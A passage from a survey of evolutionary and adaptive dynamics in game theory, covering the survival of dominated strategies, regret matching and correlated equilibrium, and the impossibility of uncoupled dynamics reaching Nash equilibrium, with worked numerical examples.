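where λ(x) is a positive speed that may vary with the state. A single population then follows the same paths as under the replicator equation, only faster or slower. With several populations the speeds may differ, as in the used-car market, and the paths may differ too.

Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer (2022), in *Excess payoff dynamics in games*, considered rules under which the change in a strategy's share depends only on the population state and on that strategy's own payoff advantage over the average. Under payoff positivity, where the change always has the same sign as the advantage, these rules also reduce to the replicator equation with a variable speed, provided there are at least three strategies and all are in use. With three equally common strategies, for example, advantages of 1, −1 and 0 must produce changes that cancel, and so must advantages of 2, −1 and −1.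 An advantage of 2 must therefore produce twice the change of an advantage of 1.

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found a condition that is weaker than aggregate monotonicity but still sufficient. A rule is *convex monotonic* if, whenever a mixture y earns more than a pure strategy i,

y₁g₁(x) + … + yₙgₙ(x) > gᵢ(x).

Akin's proof then works almost unchanged. Let

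L = y₁ ln x₁ + … + yₙ ln xₙ − ln xᵢ,

where y is a mixture that dominates i. L changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which stays above some positive number. L therefore grows without limit, and because its weighted sum of logarithms is never positive, xᵢ must go to zero.

The name "convex monotonic" comes from rules in which gᵢ(x), the growth rate of strategy i, is f(pᵢ) minus the population average of f, for a fixed function f of payoffs. The rule is monotonic if f is increasing, and convex monotonic if f is also convex, meaning that its slope never falls as payoffs rise. For example, people might copy others with a probability proportional to e^(σp), where p is the other person's payoff and σ is positive. This rule is convex monotonic because people respond more to differences among high payoffs than among low ones, whereas the people in Björnerstedt's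 model respond more to differences among low payoffs.

Hofbauer and Weibull also proved that the condition is nearly necessary. If growth depends on payoffs through a function that is not convex, some game has a strictly dominated strategy that survives from many starting points. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) gives a short argument for the case in which the opponents' behaviour is fixed in advance. In the example of the safe option and the two bets, let f(p) = p/(1 + p), which increases but flattens out, and suppose that opponents go left half the time and right half the time. Each bet then earns 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so f averages 0.375 for each bet, while it is always 0.5 for the safe option. The safe option therefore takes over the whole population, even though tossing a coin between the bets earns more on average whatever the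 opponents do.

This also explains Dekel and Scotchmer's original finding, which was for a replicator equation in discrete time. In their version, a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. The logarithm of the share therefore rises with the logarithm of the payoff, which is not a convex function. With half the population playing rock and half the fourth option, the geometric mean of the payoffs to rock, paper and scissors is only 0.32, less than the fourth option's 0.55. Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel showed that small enough steps restore elimination. Adding the same constant to all payoffs is one way to make the steps smaller. In biology, this constant represents offspring that do not depend on the game. Adding 27 is enough in this game.

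### Two tests for rules that revive absent strategies

All these conditions use growth rates, which suit imitation but not rules that let people adopt strategies nobody is using. William Sandholm used tests that apply to both. A rule satisfies *positive correlation* if, whenever the population is moving,

p₁ẋ₁ + … + pₙẋₙ > 0.

The inequality means that the direction of motion makes an acute angle with the payoff vector. Because the speeds sum to zero, it also means that speeds and payoffs covary positively across strategies. This condition is nearly the same as Friedman's weakest condition. A rule satisfies *Nash stationarity* if the population is at rest only at Nash equilibria.

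Gradient play, which failed both payoff monotonicity and payoff positivity, passes the test of positive correlation. Each strategy's speed is its payoff minus the plain average m. Subtracting m from every payoff does not change the sum, so the sum equals

(p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)²,

which is positive unless all payoffs are equal. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 2 and 2.4, for example, it is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. At the edge of the set of mixed strategies, the same calculation works for the probabilities that are free to move. Gradient play also satisfies Nash stationarity in its usual form.

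Payoff-monotonic and payoff-positive rules also satisfy positive correlation. The replicator equation does so because the sum of each strategy's growth in population share times its payoff equals the variance of payoffs across the population. It fails Nash stationarity because a population made up entirely of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma never changes, even though defecting would earn more. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic satisfies both criteria.

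Positive correlation allows many directions of motion. In *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) note that it guarantees convergence to equilibrium in potential games, where a single function describes everyone's incentives and every rule that satisfies positive correlation increases that function. They also construct a rule that satisfies positive correlation but fails to converge in some games where a strategy becomes relatively less attractive as people switch to it.

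### The feeble twin

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, asked whether rules that pass these tests eliminate strategies dominated by another pure strategy. Besides positive correlation and Nash stationarity, they assumed continuity and *innovation*. Continuity means that small changes in payoffs or in the state do not cause jumps in behaviour. Innovation means that, away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that is a best reply starts to gain users. For every rule that satisfies all four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

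The idea is easiest to see in their result for two families of rules, which extends a 2006 analysis of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic by Ulrich Berger and Josef Hofbauer. The other family includes the Smith dynamic, in which people compare their own payoff with those of other strategies and switch to each better one at a rate proportional to the gain. The construction has three steps:

1. Take a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a loss costs more than a win brings. Under these rules the population moves away from the equal mixture and cycles.
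2. Add a twin of scissors, a fourth strategy with identical payoffs. People who switch strategy choose between scissors and its twin without regard to how common each is, so both gain the same number of users. But the more common of the two loses more users. Their shares therefore become equal, and the twin's share repeatedly exceeds 1/6.
3. Reduce the twin's payoff by a small amount d in every situation. Scissors now strictly dominates this "feeble twin", but a small change in payoffs changes the cycle only slightly, so the twin remains in use.

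Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio between the shares of scissors and its twin stays constant if both earn the same payoff. If the feeble twin earns even slightly less, its share shrinks relative to that of scissors until it disappears.

To prove the general theorem, Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a single game, the hypnodisk, in which every rule in the class cycles. Close to the equal mixture of three strategies, more common strategies earn more, so positive correlation drives the population outwards. Far from it, rarer strategies earn more, which drives the population back. In the ring between the two regions, the payoff vectors turn gradually from one pattern to the other, and no state is an equilibrium. The population enters the ring and circles there forever. They then added a twin of one strategy. A cycle without the twin would pass through states where the original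 strategy, and therefore the twin, is a best reply. Innovation would bring the twin back into use, so the population cannot follow such a cycle. Reducing the twin's payoff slightly makes it dominated, which completes the proof.

The proof guarantees survival only for small penalties. The table gives calculated values of the largest penalty d at which the twin still repeatedly reaches a given share, in a game where a win pays 1, a loss −2 and a tie nothing.

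| Share of the population | Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic | Smith dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| **5%** | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| **1%** | 0.22 | 0.66 |

These penalties are large for a game whose payoffs range from −2 to 1. The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because people compare its payoff with their own. Someone losing with rock or paper may gain a lot by switching to the twin, even though scissors would be better still. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, the twin attracts people only when its payoff is above the population average.

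The theorem does not cover the replicator equation, which violates Nash stationarity and innovation, or the best-response dynamic, which is discontinuous. Both eliminate strictly dominated strategies, but Hofbauer and Sandholm call these results "knife-edge cases". When they combined 90% replicator equation with 10% Smith dynamic in a game with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1.1 for a loss, a strictly dominated "feeble twin" survived. The twin can also survive if people usually choose a best reply but sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are rare and the twin's payoff is only slightly lower than the original strategy's, its share repeatedly approaches 2/7, far more than mistakes alone would produce.

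Gradient play is discontinuous at the edge of the set of mixed strategies, so the theorem does not cover it either. While every strategy is in use, the difference between the probabilities of a dominating and a dominated strategy grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. But if both probabilities fall to zero, this difference disappears, and when both strategies later become attractive again, the dominated one can return too. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that behaviour at the edge can allow dominated strategies to survive.

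### Imitation that depends on popularity

These results suggested that imitation eliminates strategies dominated by another pure strategy, whereas innovation may not. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) attributed this difference to the fact that innovative rules favour rare strategies, as the equal inflow to the two twins shows, while standard imitation does not. They also showed that dominated strategies can survive under reasonable forms of imitation that favour rare or common strategies.

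Imitation can favour a rare strategy. Suppose two identical strategies have shares of 80% and 20%. Each person looks at two others, lists the different strategies that the three of them use, and picks one from the list at random. Someone who sees both strategies is equally likely to choose either, even if two of the three people use the common one. If everyone does this once, the rare strategy's share rises from 20% to 24.8%. A small payoff disadvantage need not cancel such a gain. If people instead adopt whichever strategy the majority of the three use, the rare strategy's share falls to 10.4%. Such conformity can protect a dominated strategy that is already popular. Neither example involves innovation, so ruling it out would not restore the result that dominated strategies are eliminated.

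### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never earns less and sometimes earns more. Even the replicator equation does not always eliminate such strategies. Weibull's example is an entry deterrence game between a potential competitor and a monopolist, with the competitor's payoff listed first.

| | Monopolist yields | Monopolist fights |
|---|---|---|
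| **Competitor enters** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Competitor stays out** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

For the monopolist, fighting is worse than yielding if the competitor enters and equally good otherwise. In one equilibrium, the competitor enters and the monopolist yields. In others, the competitor stays out because the monopolist is likely to fight. Theorists of rational play usually reject these, since a rational monopolist would yield once the competitor entered.

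Let x be the share of competitors who enter and y the share of monopolists who yield. With one population for each role, the replicator equation gives

ẋ = x(1 − x)(2y − 1),  ẏ = 2xy(1 − y).

Yielding always spreads, but more slowly when fewer competitors enter, and entry declines while fewer than half of the monopolists yield. The outcome therefore depends on whether yielding reaches half of the monopolists before entry dies out. Dividing one equation by the other shows that (1 − x)/√(y(1 − y)) is constant along every path, which determines where each path ends.

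Suppose 10% of monopolists yield at the start. If 20% of competitors enter at first, entry dies out, and by then the share of monopolists who yield has risen to only about 17%. The other 83% would still fight. If half of the competitors enter at first, yielding spreads quickly enough to make entry profitable, and eventually all competitors enter and all monopolists yield. An initial entry rate of 40% separates the two outcomes.

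Weibull proves a general version of this result for the replicator equation. If a weakly dominated strategy survives, then every opposing strategy against which it does worse than the strategy that dominates it must disappear. The threat to fight can therefore last only if entry stops. Its survival is also fragile, because even a few new entrants arriving steadily would favour monopolists who yield. Some rules with internal memory do remove weakly dominated strategies.

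### Whose failure is it?

One response to these results is to reject the rules as poor models of behaviour, because a player who can see that one strategy always earns more than another should not keep using the worse one. This objection is strongest for a single player who follows a rule such as gradient play. The rule uses the whole payoff vector at every step, so the player has enough information to notice that one entry is always lower than another.

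Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people would avoid strategies they know to be dominated, but doubt that people can always recognise them. In a large game, someone may see only a few current payoffs and never compare two strategies across all the situations that might arise. A driver may know which of two routes was quicker today without knowing whether it would be quicker in every pattern of traffic. Such people are sensible to choose something that currently does well, and the results then count against the assumption that selection by success mimics rationality. Weibull likewise held that evolutionary game theory should investigate the "as if" claim rather than try to justify the usual predictions.

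The second response is more convincing for large populations. It would be odd to call the replicator equation natural but reject a rule under which people imitate nine times out of ten and otherwise look for a better strategy themselves. Whether dominated strategies are eliminated also depends on details that an observer could hardly measure, such as whether people react more to high payoffs or to low ones. An economist who removes dominated strategies from a model before studying how play changes therefore needs evidence that the players can recognise those strategies.

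## Simple and adaptive rules, 2000 to 2013

Whether people can recognise a dominated strategy depends on what they know, remember and can work out. Weibull's criteria do not cover this, because they compare growth rates with payoffs without restricting how the growth rates arise. Hart and Mas-Colell started from the abilities of a single player. A complete plan for a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history, and ten rounds of the Stag Hunt have more than a million possible histories. Most such plans are too complicated for anyone to use, so Hart and Mas-Colell studied only plans that are *simple*, which makes them easy to carry out, and *adaptive*, which connects them with how people behave.

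They deliberately allowed players to follow these plans even if a cleverer plan would earn more, because they wanted to know which outcomes players of limited ability can reach.

### What counts as natural

In *Dynamics and Equilibrium*, an address to the world congress of the Game Theory Society, Hart (2008) explained "adaptive" as "reacting, improving". A player who follows an adaptive rule responds to experience by changing their play in a way that seems to raise their payoff. The change may not actually raise it, because the player judges by the past and the other players may change what they do. A hunter who always goes for hare follows a very simple rule, but not an adaptive one, because no experience could change the choice.

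Simplicity, which Hart paired with efficiency, covers how much computation a player does at each step, how long play takes to reach equilibrium and how much information each player needs. One can judge the computation and the information from the rule itself, but the time also depends on the game and on what the other players do.

Hart also listed procedures that are not natural:

- exhaustive search through the combinations of strategies;
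- using a mediator;
- pooling private information, after which the players compute an equilibrium together;
- fully rational learning, in which players start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose optimally.

The precomputed rule that moves hunters straight to a chosen equilibrium needs a mediator or pooled information, because somebody has to know every player's payoffs. Exhaustive search fails because the searcher does not move towards whatever looks better, and rational learning fails because it takes far more reasoning than ordinary people can do.

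Hart's *Adaptive Heuristics* (2005) placed the rules he favoured between two extremes. At one extreme are Bayesian models, which he called "learning dynamics", using the term more narrowly than usual. At the other are evolutionary dynamics, in which selection and mutation change a population and individuals need hardly think. Adaptive heuristics lie in between and are simple rules that move a player in seemingly better directions. Fictitious play is one of them, because the player chooses a best reply to the record of the opponent's past play without any theory of how the opponent thinks. The replicator equation can be an evolutionary dynamic, when animals inherit their strategies, or an adaptive heuristic, when one player keeps a score for each strategy.

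The meanings of these terms vary. In his talk for Nash's birthday, a month before the address, Hart explained "natural" without using the word "adaptive". Young (2018), in *Learning and Evolution in Games*, includes reasonable simplicity in the meaning of "adaptive".

### Equilibrium with signals

Hart and Mas-Colell's main example of a simple and adaptive rule leads to *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The game of Chicken shows how it differs from Nash equilibrium. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The payoffs below, in hundreds, come from a laboratory experiment in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022).

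| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **First goes straight** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/2 and earns 3.5 on average.

Now suppose that a referee picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. The referee privately tells each driver what to do. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 6 and disobeying earns 5. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so both options earn 3.5 on average and there is no reason to disobey. The drivers never crash, and each earns about 4.33 on average.

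In general, let φ(s) be the probability of the combination of actions s. The distribution φ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every pair of that player's actions j and k,

Σ φ(s) [u(k, s₋) − u(s)] ≤ 0.

The sum covers the combinations in which the player uses j. The player's payoff is u(s), and u(k, s₋) is what the player would get from k if the others' actions stayed the same. So a player whose signal is j cannot gain by using k instead. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

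These inequalities are linear in φ, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The set of Nash equilibria generally lacks this property, and Hart and Mas-Colell did not expect simple rules to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that players can do without the referee. After each round, a player considers the action j they have just used. For every alternative k, they work out how much more they would have earned by using k in every past round in which they used j. They divide this gain by the total number of rounds so far, and replace it by zero if it is negative. The result is the regret R(j, k). In the next round, the player switches to k with probability

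R(j, k) / μ

and otherwise repeats j. The number μ is constant and large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating j. This rule is called regret matching.

In Chicken, a driver who went straight would have earned 1 more by swerving if the other driver also went straight, and 1 less if the other driver swerved. A driver who swerved would have earned 1 less by going straight if the other driver went straight, and 1 more if the other driver also swerved. Any μ above 1 is large enough. With μ = 2, play might go as follows.

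| Round | First driver | Second driver | First driver's regret | Chance of switching | Second driver's regret | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | straight | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | swerve | swerve | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | swerve | swerve | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | straight | swerve | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 5 | straight | swerve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 3, each driver has swerved twice while the other swerved. Going straight in those two rounds would have earned 2 more in total, so each driver's regret is 2/3. The first driver happens to switch and the second does not. In round 4, the second driver earns more by swerving than by going straight, which lowers that driver's regret to 1/4. After round 5, neither driver has a reason to switch, and they repeat these actions forever.

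This example ends in a pure Nash equilibrium, but many games have none. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in every finite game, if all players use regret matching, the joint frequencies of play converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. The joint frequency of a combination of actions is the share of rounds in which the players used it. In the table, both drivers swerved in two fifths of the rounds.

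Like Robinson's theorem, this result concerns the frequencies of past play, not what players do in a given round. The frequencies approach the set and stay close to it, but need not converge to a single point. Unless they converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, they must leave the set again and again, because if they stayed inside it, all regrets would be zero and nobody would ever switch.

One part of the proof is to substitute the observed frequencies for φ in the definition. The sum is then the average gain from replacing j with k, so the regrets vanish exactly when the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria.

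Regret matchers therefore give up strictly dominated strategies, including those that only a mixture dominates. Suppose a mixture earns at least δ more than j whatever the others do, and a player has used j in a share f of the rounds. Replacing j with the mixture would have raised the average payoff by at least δf, so the regret for at least one strategy in the mixture is at least δf. Since all regrets go to zero, so does f. Under Björnerstedt's payoff-monotonic rule, by contrast, the share of the population using such a strategy can keep returning to one half.

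### The eigenvector

It remains to show that the regrets vanish. Hart and Mas-Colell first proved this for a more demanding rule, in which the player chooses the next action with probabilities q that satisfy

Σₖ q(k) R(k, j) = q(j) Σₖ R(j, k)

for every action j. If players switched at rates proportional to their regrets, the left side would be the flow into j and the right side the flow out of it. Suppose there are two actions, with R(1, 2) = 0.3 and R(2, 1) = 0.1. Balance requires 0.3 q(1) = 0.1 q(2), so the player uses action 1 with probability 1/4 and action 2 with probability 3/4.

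If action 2 earns d more than action 1 in the next round, the expected addition to the gain from replacing 1 with 2 is d/4, and the expected addition for the opposite replacement is −3d/4. Weighted by the current regrets, these are 0.3 × d/4 and −0.1 × 3d/4, which cancel. The new round is therefore not expected to push the regrets further in their present direction, whatever the opponents do, and dividing by a growing number of rounds shrinks them. David Blackwell's 1956 theorem makes this argument precise. The regrets fall roughly like 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

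A regret matcher gets close to q without calculating it. Late in the game, one more round hardly changes the regrets, so the switching probabilities stay almost constant over long blocks of rounds. Switching with these probabilities brings the frequencies of the player's actions close to q.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1999, had already found rules that lead to correlated equilibrium. Their players must solve a system of equations like the one above in every round. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, and in Foster and Vohra's procedure the matrix keeps growing as play continues. Hart and Mas-Colell say that such rules are not simple and do not describe recognisable behaviour. In their original paper they suggested the test "try to explain it verbally". Regret matching passes because a player can be told to switch more readily to another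 action the more they would have gained by using it.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a lone regret matcher cannot make the regrets vanish against all opponents, whereas someone who solves the equations can. Opponents who know the rule can choose their actions to keep the regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell reply that such calculating opponents don't belong in a study of simple behaviour, and that regret matching still works against many others. But they accept that a player who needs protection from sophisticated adversaries may have to give up simplicity.

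The chance of repeating the last action also matters, because if any positive regret made players switch for certain, two players trying to coordinate on left or right could swap sides forever, as under fictitious play. Regret matchers sometimes repeat their last action, so eventually one stays while the other moves, and they coordinate.

The theorem still holds if players switch in proportion to the square of the regret, or according to any other Lipschitz continuous function of it that is zero when there is no regret and positive otherwise, as long as the switching probabilities stay small enough. This makes the result more robust than the derivations of the replicator equation, many of which need a linear response. But if regrets are raised to ever higher powers, the player in the limit considers only the alternatives with the greatest regret. This limiting rule is a variant of fictitious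 play, and the theorem fails for it.

### Where the correlation comes from

Regret matchers randomise independently in each round, without receiving signals. Their actions become correlated because they all respond to the same history. In the table, the two drivers are in identical positions until chance separates them in round 4. From then on, their responses to the shared history lead one to swerve and the other to go straight, as a referee's instructions might have done.

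All players share the same history, but each looks only at their own regrets, so the history works more like a set of related private signals than a public announcement. Hart and Mas-Colell think it realistic that people respond to such patterns, because people notice coincidences so readily that they often find meaning in random ones. Hart generalized this as a "Law of Conservation of Coordination": there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

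In 1989 Hart and David Schmeidler represented the search for a correlated equilibrium as a zero-sum game. One imaginary player proposes a distribution over combinations of actions, and the other looks for a real player who would gain by deviating. By Robinson's theorem, fictitious play solves this game. But the imaginary player chooses everyone's actions together, so the real players would have to coordinate their moves. Hart and Mas-Colell needed many modifications to arrive at a rule that each player could follow separately.

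### A player who sees only payoffs

A regret matcher must know their own payoff table and observe the others' actions. Hart and Mas-Colell also designed a version for a player who knows neither the game nor the number of players and sees only their own payoffs. Cross's reinforcement learner has the same information.

Such a player cannot know what k would have earned in the rounds where they used j. They can estimate it from the rounds where they did use k, weighting each payoff by p(j)/p(k), where p(j) and p(k) were the probabilities of the two actions in that round. If these are always 0.8 and 0.2, a hundred rounds contain about 80 uses of j and 20 of k. Counting each payoff from k four times makes the 20 rounds stand in for the 80. The estimate is right on average because the others choose at the same time, without knowing which action the player will pick.

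The player has to experiment occasionally with every action to get payoffs from which to estimate, but rare experiments make the estimates noisy. If k is played with probability 0.01 and the action it is compared with has probability 0.99, a single lucky payoff from k counts 99 times. If everyone follows this version, the joint frequencies approach a set of approximate correlated equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by departing from their signal.

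### No regret in the long run

A less demanding standard compares the player's average payoff with what each action would have earned on average if the player had used it in every round. The difference is the *unconditional regret* for that action. In 1957 James Hannan proved that a player can drive every positive unconditional regret to zero in the long run, whatever the other players do. A rule with this property is called Hannan-consistent.

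Hart and Mas-Colell found a particularly simple rule of this kind. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its unconditional regret, counting negative values as zero. If three actions have regrets of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The player doesn't have to solve any equations, and the guarantee holds even against opponents who know the rule.

Plain fictitious play is not Hannan-consistent. In matching pennies, a fictitious player earns −1 in every round against an opponent who predicts their choices. Either always showing heads or always showing tails would have earned at least 0 on average, so the player's unconditional regret never falls below 1. Smoothed versions, in which the player usually chooses a best reply but gives every other action a small probability, can keep this regret arbitrarily low.

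Having no unconditional regret is a weaker condition than being in a correlated equilibrium. In the left-or-right coordination game, where matching gives each player 1, suppose each can also go left by a detour, which counts as going left but lowers that player's payoff by 0.1. If both take the detour on half of all days and go right on the others, they earn 0.95 on average. Always going left or always going right would earn only 0.5, so neither has any unconditional regret. But going left directly is better than taking the detour, whatever the other player does. The regret used in regret matching is therefore positive, because replacing the detour with the direct route would have added 0.05 to the average. When every player has only two actions, the two conditions are equivalent.

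### Evidence and judgement

Hart and Mas-Colell give behavioural reasons for calling regret matching adaptive. People tend to stay with their current choice for too long, and regret matchers also repeat the same action for long periods. Advertisers also rely on people's reaction to regret when they tell investors how much more they would have gained from another fund. Several models that psychologists and economists fitted to experimental data resemble regret matching, and those of Ido Erev and Alvin Roth are probably the closest.

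Friedman and colleagues had pairs of people play the same game many times, usually without knowing each other's payoffs. One game gave each player three options and had a cycle of best replies, as in Shapley's game. Its only Nash equilibrium pays each player 100, while a correlated equilibrium that avoids the worst outcomes pays each 150. Average play was close to the correlated equilibrium, although the players received no signals and could not communicate.

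The results for Chicken were mixed. When players had little information and saw what the other action would have earned, average play was close to the pure Nash equilibria. In other treatments, many pairs learned to swerve together, earning 5 each in the payoffs above. Swerving together is not a correlated equilibrium, since either driver would gain by going straight, and regret matchers could not sustain it. Some people evidently think further ahead than an adaptive rule allows. Players responded strongly when an alternative would have earned more. They differed in how they responded when it would have earned less, whereas a regret matcher ignores how much less.

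Even if the rule described behaviour perfectly, whether it is "simple" would still be a matter of judgement. With 100 actions, a regret matcher has to update 9,900 running totals, though each update is only an addition. Hart and Mas-Colell accept this but reject solving 100 equations in every round. Few people could do either in their heads, and a computer can easily do both. Their verbal test helps to explain the preference, but it sets no limit on memory or arithmetic.

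Weibull's criteria leave no such room for disagreement, because anyone who knows the growth rates and payoffs can check whether a rule is payoff monotonic. But the criteria allow rules that players could not follow. In the used-car market, the sellers moved towards the equilibrium because their speed depended on 1 − 2y, which is what buyers gain by inspecting. To apply the same rule in another market, sellers would have to know the buyers' payoffs there. Hart and Mas-Colell's limit on information excludes such rules. They call a rule *uncoupled* if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, and this part of their idea of simplicity is exact enough to support impossibility theorems.

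## Uncoupled rules and their limits, 2003 to 2010

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, wrote the limit on information as a restriction on an equation. Let xᵢ now stand for the whole strategy of player i, uᵢ for that player's payoff function and x for everyone's strategies together. In principle, a player's rule could use the entire game:

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; u₁, …, uₙ).

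An uncoupled rule uses only the player's own payoff function:

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

An uncoupled player may observe what the others do and use every entry in their own payoff table. But if that table and everybody's current strategies are the same in two games, the player must adjust their strategy in the same way in both. This seems a mild requirement, because it is usually much easier to see what other people do than to find out why.

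The older rules are all uncoupled. Fictitious play and regret matching use only the player's own payoff table and the record of play. Gradient play and the replicator equation use the player's own strategy and a payoff vector that the player can work out from their own table and the others' current strategies.

The rule that computes an equilibrium in advance is not uncoupled. Suppose both players in the Stag Hunt hunt stag with probability 0.9, and the rule is moving them towards the equilibrium in which both hunt stag. If the second hunter's share of a stag falls from 3 to 1, the only remaining equilibrium is for both to hunt hare. The rule now moves the first hunter towards hare, although the first hunter's payoffs and both hunters' current strategies have not changed.

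A rule can be uncoupled even if it always shifts a player towards the option with the lowest payoff. Earlier proofs that some class of rules fails to reach equilibrium assumed that players move in directions that seem to raise their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell dropped this assumption and showed that rules fail simply because they cannot depend on other players' payoffs.

### Three players in a circle

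Hart and Mas-Colell's main example extends a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who matches the next player earns nothing. Player i earns aᵢ for showing heads when the next player shows tails, and 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads. Jordan set all three aᵢ to 1, while Hart and Mas-Colell let them vary slightly around 1.

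No pure equilibrium exists, because three players in a circle cannot all differ from their neighbours when there are only two options. In the only equilibrium, everyone mixes, so everyone must be indifferent between heads and tails. Let xᵢ be player i's probability of heads. Player 3 is indifferent when

a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, that is, when x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own. If a₃ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.524, while the other two players' probabilities stay at 0.5.

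| | Whose payoffs it affects | Whose equilibrium strategy it determines |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | player 1 | player 2 |
| **a₂** | player 2 | player 3 |
| **a₃** | player 3 | player 1 |

Now suppose that some uncoupled rule leads to the equilibrium in every game of this family. The proof examines how the rule behaves near the equilibrium of Jordan's game:

1. Change only a₃. The equilibrium moves to a state where player 1 uses some probability y near 1/2 and the others use 1/2. The rule must be at rest there, so player 1 must not move.
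2. Player 1's payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game. By uncoupledness, player 1 does not move at this state in Jordan's game either.
3. Different values of a₃ give every y close to 1/2. In Jordan's game, then, player 1 stays put at every such y as long as the others are at 1/2. The derivative of player 1's speed with respect to player 1's own strategy is therefore zero at the equilibrium.
4. The same holds for players 2 and 3. The Jacobian, which is the matrix of all these derivatives, has only zeros on its diagonal, so its trace is zero.

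The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is zero, so, as with gradient play, they cannot all have the negative real parts needed for small deviations to die out exponentially. The zeros on the diagonal come from what the players do not know, rather than from the rule's formula as in gradient play, so no other formula of this kind can remove them.

The same reasoning restricts the rule further. Changing a₂ and a₃ together moves players 3 and 1 and leaves player 2 at 1/2, so player 1 must also stay put when player 3 deviates. To a first approximation, each player reacts only to the next one. If dᵢ is player i's deviation from 1/2, then near the equilibrium

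ḋ₁ = k₁d₂,  ḋ₂ = k₂d₃,  ḋ₃ = k₃d₁

for some constants k₁, k₂ and k₃. The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of k₁k₂k₃. If this product is not zero, the roots lie 120 degrees apart on a circle around zero, so at least one has a positive real part and some deviations grow. If it is zero, all the eigenvalues are zero.

Under gradient play, each constant is −1, and the eigenvalues are −1 and 1/2 ± 0.87i. If all three players start with the same probability of heads, their probabilities return to 1/2. From any other nearby starting point, the probabilities eventually spiral away from 1/2, and the deviation grows nearly fortyfold with each full turn of the spiral. The replicator equation behaves the same way at half the speed.

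### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the players' current strategies, so rules with internal variables need a separate analysis. The functions Fᵢ must be continuously differentiable, and Hart and Mas-Colell count a rule as convergent only if all the eigenvalues at the equilibrium have negative real parts. Their proof therefore does not rule out convergence slower than exponential. The proof also does not apply directly to fictitious play, whose direction jumps when the best reply changes, but best-reply behaviour fails to converge in Jordan's game as well.

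The contradiction arises even if the numbers aᵢ vary by only a tiny amount, so a player who knew the others' payoffs approximately would still face it. It does not arise in some restricted families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own, so requiring rules to be uncoupled removes no information, and Robinson's theorem is consistent with the impossibility result.

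A second example in the same paper shows that the difficulty also arises when the equilibrium is pure. Two players each choose a point in a disk. Near the centre, each does best by going in the same direction as the other but twice as far out. The payoffs farther out ensure that the only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. Player 1 cannot tell this game from one in which player 2 has a reason to stay at some point z. In that other game, a convergent rule must draw player 1 to 2z, so it must do the same in the original game. The same argument applies to player 2. If both players start slightly off-centre in the same direction and move towards these targets at equal speeds, they drive each other outwards.

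Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger had shown in 1995 that players are at a Nash equilibrium if each knows their own payoffs and the others' strategies, and replies optimally. An uncoupled player has exactly this information, which is enough to justify staying at an equilibrium but does not guarantee that players can reach one.

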